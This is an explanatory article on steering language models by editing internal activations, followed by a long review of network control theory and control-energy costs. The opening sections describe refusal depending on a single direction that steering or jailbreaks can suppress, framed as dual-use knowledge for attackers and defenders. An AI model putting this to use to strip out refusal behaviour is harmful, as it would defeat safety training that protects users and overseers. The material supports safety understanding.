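# Sparse internal control points in language models as steering tools and attack surfaces

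## Language models, internal interventions and levels of access

A large language model is a neural network that extends a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using billions of small calculations. Researchers can change a model's behaviour without retraining it by altering a few of the intermediate results while it runs, a technique called activation steering. Adding one fixed list of numbers at one place in the network is sometimes enough to make the model continue a positive film review negatively or refuse a harmless request.

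If a few locations inside a language model govern a behaviour, anyone who can write to them can steer that behaviour. A developer might use them to keep the model within safe bounds, and an attacker might use them to push it outside those bounds. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of steering across many kinds of behaviour, describes this knowledge as dual-use and concludes that developers need to secure the interfaces to a model's activations as well as its weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, addresses how to choose a small set of internal variables that changes one behaviour and leaves the rest alone. Whether such locations are useful controls or vulnerabilities depends largely on what is inside the model and who has access to it.

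### Inside a transformer

Almost every leading language model is a transformer, a design built from a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Each layer then makes two additions to that vector, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update like this:

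x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running vector x is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

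An attention block consists of attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from one token's stream into another's. For example, a head can copy information about a name into the stream of a later pronoun that refers to it. A feed-forward block consists of neurons and processes each token separately. Each neuron compares the token's stream with one set of learned numbers to produce a single value, then adds a second set of learned numbers to the stream in proportion to that value.

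Those learned numbers are weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the values the model computes afresh for each token, including the neuron's output and the stream itself. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller body of text, makes a lasting change to the weights. Steering changes activations, and its effect stops when it is switched off.

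Steering is possible largely because layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. A vector added from outside therefore persists in the same way as a layer's own output, and every later layer receives it as input. A control site is a specified place where someone makes such a change, for example the residual stream after layer 12, one attention head or one neuron. A control point is a control site, or one direction at a site, that has a large effect on some behaviour when changed.

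### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction goes back to work on word vectors in the early 2010s. Researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman", which suggested that a direction in the vector space represented gender. The modern version, the linear representation hypothesis, is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

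Sentiment is a well-studied case. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to look for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, models that are tiny by present standards. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five resulting directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A random direction scored below 0.03 against all of them. The sentiment direction also had a causal effect, since a model classifying film reviews lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy when the researchers removed it.

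Not everything in a model works this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples: several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some arrange numbers in a spiral. Results also depend on how the concept is defined. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers did poorly at telling black pieces from white (62–75% accuracy) but reached 99% at telling "my" pieces from "yours". Lee and colleagues argue that a claim that a feature is represented linearly is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location inside it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. So "the sentiment direction" is shorthand for a direction in one model, at one layer, found with one set of examples.

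Refusal is the behaviour of most concern here. Developers use safety training to make a model decline harmful requests, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and then on people's judgements of its outputs. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, stress that this training shapes what the model outputs but does not constrain how the model organises refusal internally. Researchers have to discover afterwards where refusal ends up in the model, and in some models it can depend on a single direction.

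### Adding and removing a direction

The basic steering operation is

h ← h + αv

where h is the activation at the chosen site, v is the steering direction and α is the dose, a single number that sets how hard to push. Most steering methods amount to this, according to Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, whose own tests found them still unreliable on realistic tasks.

A common way to get v is to run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose, unrealistically, that the residual stream had only two dimensions. Two positive sentences give the activations (1, 3) and (0, 4), with average (0.5, 3.5). Two negative ones give (−3, 0) and (−4, 1), with average (−3.5, 0.5). Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives v = (4, 3), which has length 5.

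To see how positive any state is, measure how far it lies along v by computing (4h₁ + 3h₂)/5. The positive sentences score 2.6 and 2.4, and the negative ones −2.4 and −2.6. Now take a new, mildly negative sentence with h = (−2, 1), which scores −1. Steering it at different doses gives:

| Dose α | New activation | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (−4, −0.5) | −3.5 |
| 0 | (−2, 1) | −1 |
| 0.5 | (0, 2.5) | 1.5 |
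| 1 | (2, 4) | 4 |

A dose of 0.5 makes the state positive. A dose of 1 pushes it to 4, well beyond either of the positive sentences that produced v, and the later layers may never have processed a state that extreme. Tigges and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with a real language model. They started from a rave review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction, and the completions grew steadily more negative while staying more or less coherent.

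Removing a direction is a different operation. It subtracts from h whatever part of h lies along v:

h ← h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

Here h·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖v‖² is the squared length of v. For the new sentence, h·v = −8 + 3 = −5 and ‖v‖² = 25, so the operation subtracts −0.2 times v and leaves (−1.2, 1.6), with a score of exactly 0. The operation has no strength to set, because h·v determines the size of the change. The positive sentence at (1, 3) and the negative one at (−3, 0) both become (−1.08, 1.44), so the later layers receive identical input and produce the same output for both. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, the two sentences would still differ in many other ways, but not along v.

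The example simplifies two things. First, it puts zero halfway between positive and negative. Real activations need not be centered this way, so researchers sometimes replace a component with its average value over a dataset instead of with zero. Second, the two sets of sentences differ only in sentiment, whereas in practice v picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *VIAS* when they tried to build separate directions for workplace values such as integrity and accountability. They first contrasted answers that followed all the relevant values with answers that broke them. This gave nearly the same vector each time, with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94, because the vectors mostly captured a general direction for compliance. Contrasts that dropped one value at a time reduced the overlap to between 0.09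 and 0.45.

### Four levels of access

Everything so far assumes access to the model's activations, which most people who use language models don't have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access for outside evaluators into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Four levels are more convenient for describing who can use a control point.

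At the first level, a person can only write prompts, which can change the activations only to values that some text produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely produces a state that no prompt can. Prompts are strings from a finite vocabulary, so the states they can produce form a countable set of points in a continuous space. The result covers random steering vectors and vectors built as a difference of averages. Even a vector chosen to match some prompt's state at one token leads to a mismatch at the next. They conclude that success at steering a model does not by itself show that users could get the same behaviour with prompts.

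That conclusion is right, but the theorem rules out only an exact match. It does not rule out a prompt that produces a similar state or leads to the same words in another way. Coalson and Hong measured six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and all six lowered the model's activation along its refusal direction. Prompts can apparently change some of the same activations that steering does, though less directly.

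The second level is fine-tuning through a service. The customer uploads training examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the weights on its own servers. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects outlast any one conversation. The customer controls the data, but the training process determines which weights change. Charnock and colleagues class this as grey-box access. They call access white-box only if it also lets an evaluator write the loss function (the formula that training optimises) or change the model's internal states.

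A hosted steering interface, the third level, gives a person a few labelled controls on a model that someone else runs. In December 2024, the company Goodfire opened one called Ember, which let users increase or decrease the strength of named features in two Llama models. One of its demonstrations strengthened a refusal feature whenever it detected a jailbreak. Goodfire also removed features tied to harmful content, filtered inputs and outputs, and asked safety researchers who wanted the removed features to apply for access. AI Engineer, which runs a conference where Goodfire showed the product, reports that the company deprecated the interface in February 2026. Anthropic tested a similar interface, which according to the news site The Decoder offered selected developers a subset of the internal features of its model Claude for research, not production. In both cases, the host chose which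 features users could adjust and could withdraw access to them.

Someone who holds a model's weights can use it without a host's restrictions. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and weights can also be stolen. The holder can read and change any activation at any site, add any vector at any strength, fine-tune with any data and loss function, or edit the weights by hand. Steering is only one of these options, and rarely the only one that would work. A weak point that only weight-holders can reach therefore matters a great deal for an open-weight model and much less for one behind an interface, as long as that model's weights stay private.

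### What "few" counts

Claims that a behaviour depends on "a few" internal places can refer to quite different things. A hypothetical but typical model might have 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 16,384 neurons, and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

| What someone changes | Numbers to set |
|---|---|
| The strength of one fixed direction at one layer | 1 |
| One neuron's activation | 1 |
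| One attention head's output, before its final projection | 128 |
| An arbitrary vector in one layer's residual stream | 4,096 |
| One neuron's weights | 8,192 |
| One attention head's weights | 2,097,152 |

The first four rows are per token, while a change to the weights applies to every token from then on. The first and fourth rows describe interventions at the same single site, but one lets the user set only a single number, how far to move forward or back along a fixed direction, while the other lets the user set thousands of numbers independently. Whoever built the fixed direction had to choose all 4,096 of its entries beforehand.

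A single direction can involve many neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that their sentiment directions were not sparse, meaning that the vectors were not concentrated in a few coordinates. Removing one direction at every layer counts as one direction but 32 sites. Percentages can also mislead, since 0.1% of this model's neurons is about 520 neurons, with about 4.3 million weights in total.

Zhang deals with the problem by counting pairs, each made up of a site and a direction. A site is defined by a layer, a component, a token position and a slice of the activation there. Each pair is a candidate for control and has a cost, and one site can supply many candidates. Zhang calls the pairs in use "driver nodes", a term from control theory, where researchers count the independent inputs that someone outside the system can set.

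## How few inputs are enough to control a network

Zhang's term "driver nodes" comes from control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how outside inputs steer a system. Engineers have long used it on aircraft, circuits and robots. In recent years, network scientists have also applied it to systems that nobody designed, such as food webs and the proteins in a cell. They want to know how many nodes, and which ones, need outside inputs to put the whole network into any chosen state. Their answers range from one node to nearly all of them, depending largely on a few modelling assumptions.

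### Kalman's test

The usual starting point is a linear model:

x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of n numbers, one for the state of each node, and x′ is how fast they change. A is an n × n table of weights. The entry in row i and column j is how strongly node j directly affects node i, or zero if there is no link. u lists the outside inputs, which can vary over time, and B records which nodes each input acts on. The system is controllable if some choice of u can take it from any starting state to any final state in finite time.

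In 1963, Rudolf Kalman published the standard test for controllability. The test places the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in one matrix. The system is controllable if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent. B shows where an input enters the network, AB shows where it gets to after one link, and A²B shows where it gets to after two. Starting from rest, the inputs can produce only states that are weighted sums of these columns. If the columns span fewer than n dimensions, some states are unreachable, however strong the inputs are.

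Take a chain of three nodes, in which node 1 pushes node 2 and node 2 pushes node 3. All weights are 1, and the only input acts on node 1:

B = (1, 0, 0)

AB = (0, 1, 0)

A²B = (0, 0, 1)

The rank is 3, so one input at the head of the chain controls all three nodes. Now rearrange the nodes into a star, in which node 1 is a hub that pushes nodes 2 and 3 directly:

B = (1, 0, 0)

AB = (0, 1, 1)

A²B = (0, 0, 0)

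The rank is only 2, so the star can't be fully controlled from the hub. The two leaves receive the same push at the same moment, so they always move together. Changing the weights doesn't help, because if the hub pushes node 3 twice as hard as node 2, node 3 always moves twice as far. A second input, at either leaf, makes the star fully controllable.

Although the hub fails Kalman's test, it can still move itself and the common level of the leaves to any values. It cannot change the difference between the leaves, but someone who only wants to raise both needs no second input. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016), a long review of this field, uses the rank to measure how much of a network a node can control. For this hub, that is two dimensions out of three.

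### Wiring without weights

Kalman's test requires the value of every weight in the network, and nobody knows all the weights for most real networks. Even with perfect measurements, the test becomes unreliable for large n, because high powers of A produce extremely large or small numbers and rounding errors can change the computed rank.

In 1974, Ching-Tai Lin got around this by considering only which links exist. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of non-zero weights makes it pass Kalman's test. If one choice passes, almost every choice does, and the exceptions are coincidences that a tiny change in one weight would remove.

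Adding links between the two leaves of the star, one in each direction, can produce such a coincidence. With all weights equal to 1, the leaves are still identical, so AB and A²B are both (0, 1, 1) and the network fails the rank test. If the link from node 2 to node 3 has a weight of 1.01 instead, A²B becomes (0, 1, 1.01) and the rank rises to 3. The network is therefore structurally controllable, although driving two such similar leaves to different states would take very large inputs, or high control energy.

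Lin proved that a network can fail structurally in only two ways. Either it has a node that no input can reach, or it has a group of nodes with fewer nodes and inputs pointing into it than the group has members. The two leaves of the original star are such a group, because only the hub points to them.

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) used Lin's result to count the inputs a network needs. Their method uses a matching, a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. A maximum matching is the largest such set, and a node is unmatched if none of the chosen links ends at it. They proved that the unmatched nodes form a minimum driver set, meaning that giving each of them its own input makes the network structurally controllable and that fewer independent inputs would not be enough. A network with N nodes and M links in its maximum matching needs N − M drivers,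 or 1 if M equals N.

In the chain, the matching can include both links. Only the head is left unmatched, so one driver is enough. In the star, the two links share a starting point, so the matching can include only one of them. That leaves the hub and one leaf unmatched, so the star needs two drivers. Either leaf can be the second driver, and networks often have several minimum driver sets, all the same size.

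Roughly, a node can pass independent control to only one other node. The matching links nodes into separate paths, each of which needs an input at its first node. It can also form closed loops, which need no independent input but must still receive a signal from somewhere. A standard algorithm finds a maximum matching quickly even in large networks, whereas checking every possible set of drivers with Kalman's test would take almost 2ᴺ rank calculations.

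### Why sparse and uneven networks need many drivers

Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied this method to real networks and found that the number of drivers depended mainly on how many links each node had. Driver nodes tended not to be hubs. Matching helps explain this, because a node with many incoming links has many chances for one of them to be in the matching, while a node with no incoming links, such as the hub of the star, always needs its own input.

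They also found that sparse and uneven networks need the most drivers. Liu and Barabási give formulas for two kinds of model network. In a large network wired at random, with an average of k links per node (incoming and outgoing together), the share of driver nodes falls roughly as

e^(−k/2)

For k = 10, this is about 0.7%. Many real networks are much less even, with a few large hubs and many nodes that have only one or two links. For networks like these, the share falls roughly as

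e^(−(k/2)(1 − 1/(γ − 1)))

where γ measures how even the network is. With the same ten links per node and γ = 3, the share is about 8%, more than ten times as high. As γ approaches 2, the share approaches 100%. The star is the limiting case. A hub with 99 leaves needs 99 drivers, because the hub can pass independent control to only one leaf.

These findings depend on placing the state on the nodes. In 2012, Nepusz and Vicsek studied a model in which the state sits on the links and each node combines incoming signals into outgoing ones. In that model, driver nodes tend to be hubs with many outgoing links, and uneven networks need fewer drivers than even ones. The finding that drivers avoid hubs therefore applies to one class of models, and it shouldn't be extended to a new kind of network without checking which class fits.

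### Nodes with dynamics of their own

A more basic objection appeared within weeks. In the networks above, a node that receives no push keeps its value forever. Real nodes rarely do this. For example, proteins degrade, and neurons return to a resting level. *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) added a term −pᵢxᵢ to the equation for each node i, so that its value decays at a rate pᵢ.

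Mathematically, this term is a link from the node to itself. No two of these self-links share a start or an end, so together they form a matching that covers every node. M then equals N, and the formula gives one driver however the network is wired.

The star shows how this works. Let node 2 decay at rate 1 and node 3 at rate 2, with no decay at the hub:

B = (1, 0, 0)

AB = (0, 1, 1)

A²B = (0, −1, −2)

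The rank is now 3, so the hub alone controls the network. A push at the hub raises both leaves equally at first, but node 3 decays faster. By timing a series of pushes, an operator can bring the two leaves to any pair of values. The hub is enough to control the star unless both leaves decay at exactly the same rate.

"One input" here means one signal, which may have to act on many nodes at once. Cowan and colleagues proved that the signal need only connect to the smallest set of nodes from which all the others can be reached by following links. If the star's links are reversed, so that they run from the leaves to the hub, no link leads to any leaf, and the signal must connect to every leaf.

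Cowan and colleagues accept the 2011 theorem but object to the assumption that nodes have no dynamics of their own unless the data include a self-link. They point out that a linear network with no self-links can never settle back to rest on its own, as many natural systems do. They concede that ignoring decay may be reasonable when control acts much faster than the nodes decay.

Liu and Barabási question a different assumption, that the decay rates are independent. If every node decays at exactly the same rate, the network needs as many drivers as it would with no decay. If some nodes have one rate and the rest another, it needs the fewest drivers when the two groups are the same size. The number of drivers therefore depends on how decay rates vary across the nodes, as well as on the wiring.

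Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that one input could control a large real network "neither reasonable nor practical" and took it as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Structural controllability treats every weight as either zero or not zero, so a decay rate of 0.001 can change the answer as much as a rate of 1. They argued that it matters more whether a system is almost uncontrollable. This is a strong argument against concluding much from driver counts alone, whether the count is one or several thousand.

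### Nonlinear networks

Most real systems are also nonlinear, so their responses are not proportional to their inputs. A common approach is to linearise the system, replacing its true equations near some state with their best linear approximation. *Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2011) proposed steering a nonlinear network through a series of nearby states, linearising at each one. It concluded that a single driver, placed at any node, could control any network with links in both directions and one state variable per node.

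Sun, Cornelius and colleagues (2011), in *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"*, replied with a counterexample that has only two nodes. In one version of it, the input acts on node 1, and node 2 obeys

x₂′ = ½(x₁² + x₂²)

Squares are never negative, so x₂ can never fall, no matter what anyone does to node 1. The network is not controllable from node 1. Near the state where both values are 1, however, the linear approximation is

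x₂′ ≈ x₁ + x₂ − 1

In this approximation, a sufficiently negative x₁ would make x₂ fall. But moving x₁ from 1 to below 0 takes the system far from the state where the approximation holds. In the true equation, x₁² grows again once x₁ passes zero, and x₂ keeps rising.

Sun and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Unless every node has its own input, a linear system at almost any state can reach some nearby states only by a detour. The detour's length doesn't approach zero as the target gets closer, so the path can leave the region where a linear approximation is valid.

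Linearisation can also make a system look harder to control than it is. Liu and Barabási give the example of a car with two inputs, driving speed and steering speed, and four state variables: its two coordinates, its heading and the angle of its front wheels. When the equations are linearised around a state with the wheels straight, neither input can change the heading or the sideways position, so the linear model fails Kalman's test. The real car is controllable, because a driver can shift it sideways by combining small movements forwards and backwards with turns of the wheel, as in parallel parking.

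A linear approximation can therefore suggest too few or too many drivers, so it can't determine the minimum number for a nonlinear network. However, if the linear approximation at an equilibrium passes the test, the nonlinear system is controllable in some neighbourhood of that point. More generally, the number of inputs needed depends on the equations as well as the wiring. According to Sun and colleagues, some nonlinear systems need as many inputs as they have state variables, while others may need only a few. They also distinguish reaching a state from staying there. If the system would not remain in the target state by itself, holding it there generally requires direct control of every node.

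### Finding the fewest nodes

The number of independent signals is different from the number of nodes they act on. Someone who has to attach a physical device to each node may care more about the second number. In 2014, Olshevsky studied the minimal controllability problem, which is to find the smallest set of nodes on which inputs must act to control a linear network whose exact weights are known. Olshevsky proved that the problem is NP-hard whether each chosen node has its own input or all of them share a single signal. The table compares the version with separate inputs to related problems, using results that Liu and Barabási collect.

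| Quantity to minimise | Information available | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent signals | Wiring only | Fast, by maximum matching |
| Independent signals | Exact weights | Fast, from the eigenvalues of A |
| Nodes that receive an input | Wiring only | Fast |
| Nodes that receive an input | Exact weights | NP-hard |

Knowing the weights makes the problem harder. A linear network typically has n patterns of activity that each grow or fade as a whole, and the inputs have to influence all of them. With particular weights, a given node may happen to have no influence on some of these patterns. Choosing the fewest nodes that cover every pattern is then like choosing the fewest interpreters who together speak every language on a list. The wiring-only version assumes that such coincidences don't occur.

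NP-hardness means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Testing every possible set of nodes is infeasible even for modest networks, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 nodes out of 1,000.

NP-hardness concerns finding the exact minimum in the worst case. A search can still find a small set that works, for example by repeatedly adding whichever node helps most. If it finds a set of 20 nodes that controls a network, then 20 are enough, but a smaller set may exist.

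### Which nodes matter most

The driver count also provides a way to classify nodes. Remove one node, count the drivers again, and compare:

- An indispensable node is one whose removal increases the number of drivers.
- A neutral node is one whose removal leaves the number unchanged.
- A dispensable node is one whose removal reduces the number.

The middle node of the three-node chain is indispensable, because removing it leaves two unconnected nodes that each need an input. A leaf of the three-node star is dispensable, because removing it leaves a two-node chain, which needs one driver instead of two. The star's hub is neutral, because removing it leaves two isolated leaves, which still need two drivers. The classes describe how removing a node changes the number of drivers needed, not how influential the node is. The hub is neutral even though it is the only node in the star that influences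 any other.

Indispensable nodes are not the ones to apply inputs to either, because no node in a minimum driver set can be indispensable. Removing a driver takes away one unmatched node and at most one link of the matching, so the number of drivers can't go up. Zhang, Pan and Zhang (2022), in *Control hubs of complex networks and a polynomial-time identification algorithm*, study a related group they call control hubs. These nodes lie in the middle of a control path whichever minimum driver set is used, so they are never drivers themselves. The paper describes them as the most vulnerable spots in a network, because disturbing one may defeat every control scheme that uses a minimum driver set.

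In this framework, the best nodes for controlling the network are different from the nodes whose failure does the most damage. This may not hold in other systems, including language models, where one direction might fill both roles. Evidence that a component is a good place to steer from is therefore not evidence that losing it would be especially harmful, or vice versa. Designers can also prepare for the loss of an input by adding backup actuators.

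### Proteins that viruses exploit

Biologists have used these classes to look for proteins involved in disease. Vinayagam, Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *Controllability analysis of the directed human protein interaction network identifies disease genes*, analysed a map of 6,339 human proteins and 34,813 directed links between them. The links represent the flow of signals in a cell, and an algorithm predicted their directions. Because cells are nonlinear, the researchers claimed to describe control only near a cell's normal balanced state.

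They found that 36% of the proteins were drivers. When they classified the proteins by the effect of removing each one, 21% were indispensable, 42% neutral and 37% dispensable. Products of known cancer genes were overrepresented among the indispensable proteins, even after the researchers adjusted for how many links each protein had and how much biologists had written about it. Using data from 1,547 cancer patients, they identified 56 indispensable genes that are frequently duplicated or deleted in tumours, 46 of which had no previous association with cancer.

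The results for viruses were weaker. Across 208 networks of interactions between human and viral proteins, viruses commonly targeted indispensable proteins, but the association was weak once Vinayagam and colleagues adjusted for each protein's number of links. Viruses tend to target well-connected proteins, which are more likely to be indispensable, so most of the pattern may have little to do with control.

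In *A dual controllability analysis of influenza virus-host protein-protein interaction networks*, Ackerman, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) looked for potential drug targets by comparing the protein networks of a healthy cell and an infected one. For the healthy cell, they used the more reliable part of the same map, with 6,281 proteins and 31,079 links. To represent infection, they added 11 influenza A proteins and 2,592 links from these to 752 human proteins.

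Both networks needed 2,463 drivers. The 11 viral proteins replaced 11 human proteins as drivers, and no human protein moved between the indispensable, neutral and dispensable categories. About 25% of the virus's targets were indispensable, compared with 19% of all the human proteins. However, the targets also had more links than average, and the researchers did not match their random comparison sets to the targets by number of links.

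The researchers then classified the proteins a second way, by whether each belongs to all, some or none of the minimum driver sets. Infection moved 24 human proteins from "all" to "some", and Ackerman and colleagues recommended studying these 24 further as drug targets. But this change follows almost automatically from how they built the network. A node belongs to every minimum driver set only if it has no incoming links. Every viral link runs from a viral protein to a human one, so a human protein with no incoming links gains one when the virus targets it, and leaves the "all" group. The 24 proteins are the virus's targets that had no incoming links on the original map, and some of them may lack such links only because the map is incomplete.

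A check against laboratory evidence was inconclusive. Six earlier studies had silenced human genes to find which ones influenza needs to replicate. Five of the 24 proteins were identified by at least one of these studies, a higher rate than for any of the general classes, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25).

The numbers also depend heavily on which map is used. *Elucidating gene expression patterns across multiple biological contexts* (Figueiredo, Díaz del Ser and colleagues, 2022) applied the same kind of analysis to a different map of human proteins, with about 23 links per protein instead of 5. Only 14% of the proteins were drivers and 9% were indispensable, while 75% were neutral. The theory predicts fewer drivers in a denser network, but both maps describe the same human cell.

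The objection about node dynamics applies here too, since Cowan and colleagues give proteins as an example of nodes that decay at different rates. If the model gives each protein its own decay rate, the network needs only one input signal, and removing any protein doesn't change that number, so every protein is neutral. The association with cancer genes is evidence that a protein's position in the network matters, but it doesn't show that cells need thousands of separate inputs or that a drug acting on an indispensable protein would control the cell.

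## The energy cost of using few inputs

A network that passes Kalman's test may still be impossible to control in practice, because the test shows only that suitable inputs exist. Those inputs may be too large for any real device to supply, or so finely balanced that a small error makes them fail. Engineers therefore also measure control energy, the sum of the squared inputs needed to reach a state.

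### Two leaves that are nearly alike

A hub can control two leaves by itself as long as they decay at different rates, but the cost depends on how different the rates are. This is easiest to see in discrete time, where the network changes in steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Suppose the hub has no dynamics of its own, so its value at each step is the latest input. Each leaf's new value is its previous value multiplied by a self-weight, plus the hub's previous value. The self-weights are 0.5 and 0.4. Everything starts at zero, and an operator who can drive only the hub has three steps to reach the state (0, 1, −1), where the hub is at 0 and the leaves are at 1 and −1.

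If the inputs are u₀, u₁ and u₂, the final values are:

hub = u₂

first leaf = 0.5u₀ + u₁

second leaf = 0.4u₀ + u₁

The only solution is 20, −9 and 0, which has an energy of 400 + 81 = 481.

| Step | Input | Hub | First leaf | Second leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −9 | −9 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The operator has to push both leaves up to 20, let one step of decay separate them by 2, and then pull them both back down. If the self-weights are 0.5 and 0.49, the leaves separate much more slowly, so the operator has to push them up to 200 first. The inputs are then 200, −99 and 0, and the energy is 49,801. Making the leaves ten times as similar means the task takes about a hundred times as much energy. Small errors in the input also have large effects. If the first input is 202 instead of 200, the leaves finish at 2 and −0.02 instead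 of 1 and −1.

With unlimited steps, the energy for the first star falls only from 481 to about 203. Adding a second input reduces it far more. If the operator can also drive the second leaf, an input of 1 to the hub at the second step and −2 to that leaf at the third step reaches the target with an energy of 5, whichever self-weight the leaf has. The minimum energy may be slightly lower.

Some targets take little energy to reach in either star. For example, raising both leaves to 1 requires only a single input of 1 to the hub, so the energy is 1.

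### The Gramian

The controllability Gramian is a matrix that contains the cost of reaching every state. In discrete time, it is

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + (A²B)(A²B)ᵀ + …

with one term for each step allowed. The ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. The terms use the same columns as Kalman's test, but the test checks only whether the columns span the whole space. The Gramian also reflects how long they are and how close they come to being parallel. The least energy that takes the network from rest to a state x is xᵀW⁻¹x.

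An eigenvector of W is a direction that W stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching. Moving the network one unit along an eigenvector takes energy 1/λ, so movement along a direction with a small eigenvalue takes a lot of energy, and movement along one with a zero eigenvalue is impossible. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) measures the difficulty of controlling a network by the smallest eigenvalue of W, because 1/λ_min is the energy needed to reach the hardest state at distance 1 from rest.

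For the star with self-weights 0.5 and 0.4, the part of W that concerns the leaves is

| | First leaf | Second leaf |
|---|---|---|
| First leaf | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| Second leaf | 1.2 | 1.16 |

Its eigenvalues are about 2.41, for moving the leaves together, and 0.0042, for moving them apart. The target (0, 1, −1) lies almost exactly in the direction that requires the most energy, so 481 is close to the maximum for any state at that distance.

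### How the cost grows with the network

Pasqualetti and colleagues start with a chain in which each link halves the signal and only the first node receives an input. The chain passes Kalman's controllability test at any length. However, each added node doubles the input needed to move the last node by 1, which quadruples the energy. The energy is 4ⁿ⁻¹ for n nodes, or about 262,000 for 10 nodes and 275 billion for 20.

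They then prove a general result for stable symmetric networks. Stable means that activity dies away by itself, and symmetric means that every link has the same weight in both directions. If ρ is the largest eigenvalue of A in absolute size, and inputs act on m of the n nodes, then the worst-case energy is at least

(1 − ρ²) / ρ^(2(⌈n/m⌉ − 1))

where ⌈n/m⌉ is n/m rounded up. The reason is that m inputs can add at most m new dimensions per step. Covering all n dimensions takes about n/m steps, so some direction depends entirely on inputs that the operator applied at least that long ago. By the end, the effects of those inputs have mostly faded, and the operator has to make them very large to compensate.

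With ρ = 0.9, for example, the bound for a network of 100 nodes and one input is about 220 million. Ten inputs reduce it to about 1.3. A network of 1,000 nodes with ten inputs has the same bound as 100 nodes with one, because the bound depends only on the ratio n/m for a given ρ. If the network grows and the number of inputs doesn't, the energy grows exponentially. To keep the energy below a fixed limit, the number of inputs has to grow in proportion to the network.

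Pasqualetti and colleagues also construct a strategy to show that a fixed fraction of nodes is enough for some networks, which a lower bound can't show. They divide the network into clusters and place inputs on all the nodes that link one cluster to another. Each cluster's inputs cancel whatever arrives from its neighbours and steer the cluster as if it were alone. The energy then depends on the clusters and on how strongly they are connected, not on how many there are. In a ring of identical clusters, adding more clusters leaves the bound on the energy unchanged.

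The energy needed does not always grow exponentially. If each link in the chain doubled the signal instead of halving it, no state at distance 1 would take more than 1 unit of energy to reach. Bof, Baggio and Zampieri (2015), in *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, extend the bound to many networks with one-way links, provided that no weights are negative and every node can reach every other. Their bound depends on the ratio of each node's influence on the network to the network's influence on that node. When this ratio is similar for all nodes, the network is hard to control with few inputs. When it varies widely, the bound is weaker, and a few inputs at influential nodes may be enough.

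### When the calculation fails

The inputs can also be hard to compute accurately. The formula for the lowest-energy inputs uses W⁻¹, and computing this inverse is unreliable when W is ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest. Small rounding errors in W then become large errors in the inputs.

*Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control* (Sun and Motter, 2013) shows that Kalman's test does not detect this problem. Its example is a chain in continuous time with every weight equal to 1. Kalman's matrix for this chain is the identity matrix, which is perfectly conditioned. Yet the Gramian is nearly singular, meaning that it has an eigenvalue close to zero, and it gets exponentially closer to singular as the chain grows. With only three nodes and one unit of time, the hardest state to reach at distance 1 already requires an input energy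 of about 900. An input at the head reaches the later nodes as smoother and smoother versions of the same signal, and over a short time these versions are hard to tell apart.

They then simulated random networks of 100 or more nodes with about ten links each. Every node had dynamics of its own, so in theory a single input could control the whole network. For each network they chose a starting state and a target, calculated the lowest-energy inputs with ordinary computer precision, and counted the attempt as successful if the calculated path ended within a millionth of a unit of the target. With few inputs, every attempt failed. When inputs acted on roughly 20% of the nodes, the success rate rose abruptly from zero to almost one. As networks got larger, the jump became sharper and the share of nodes at which it happened rose slowly.

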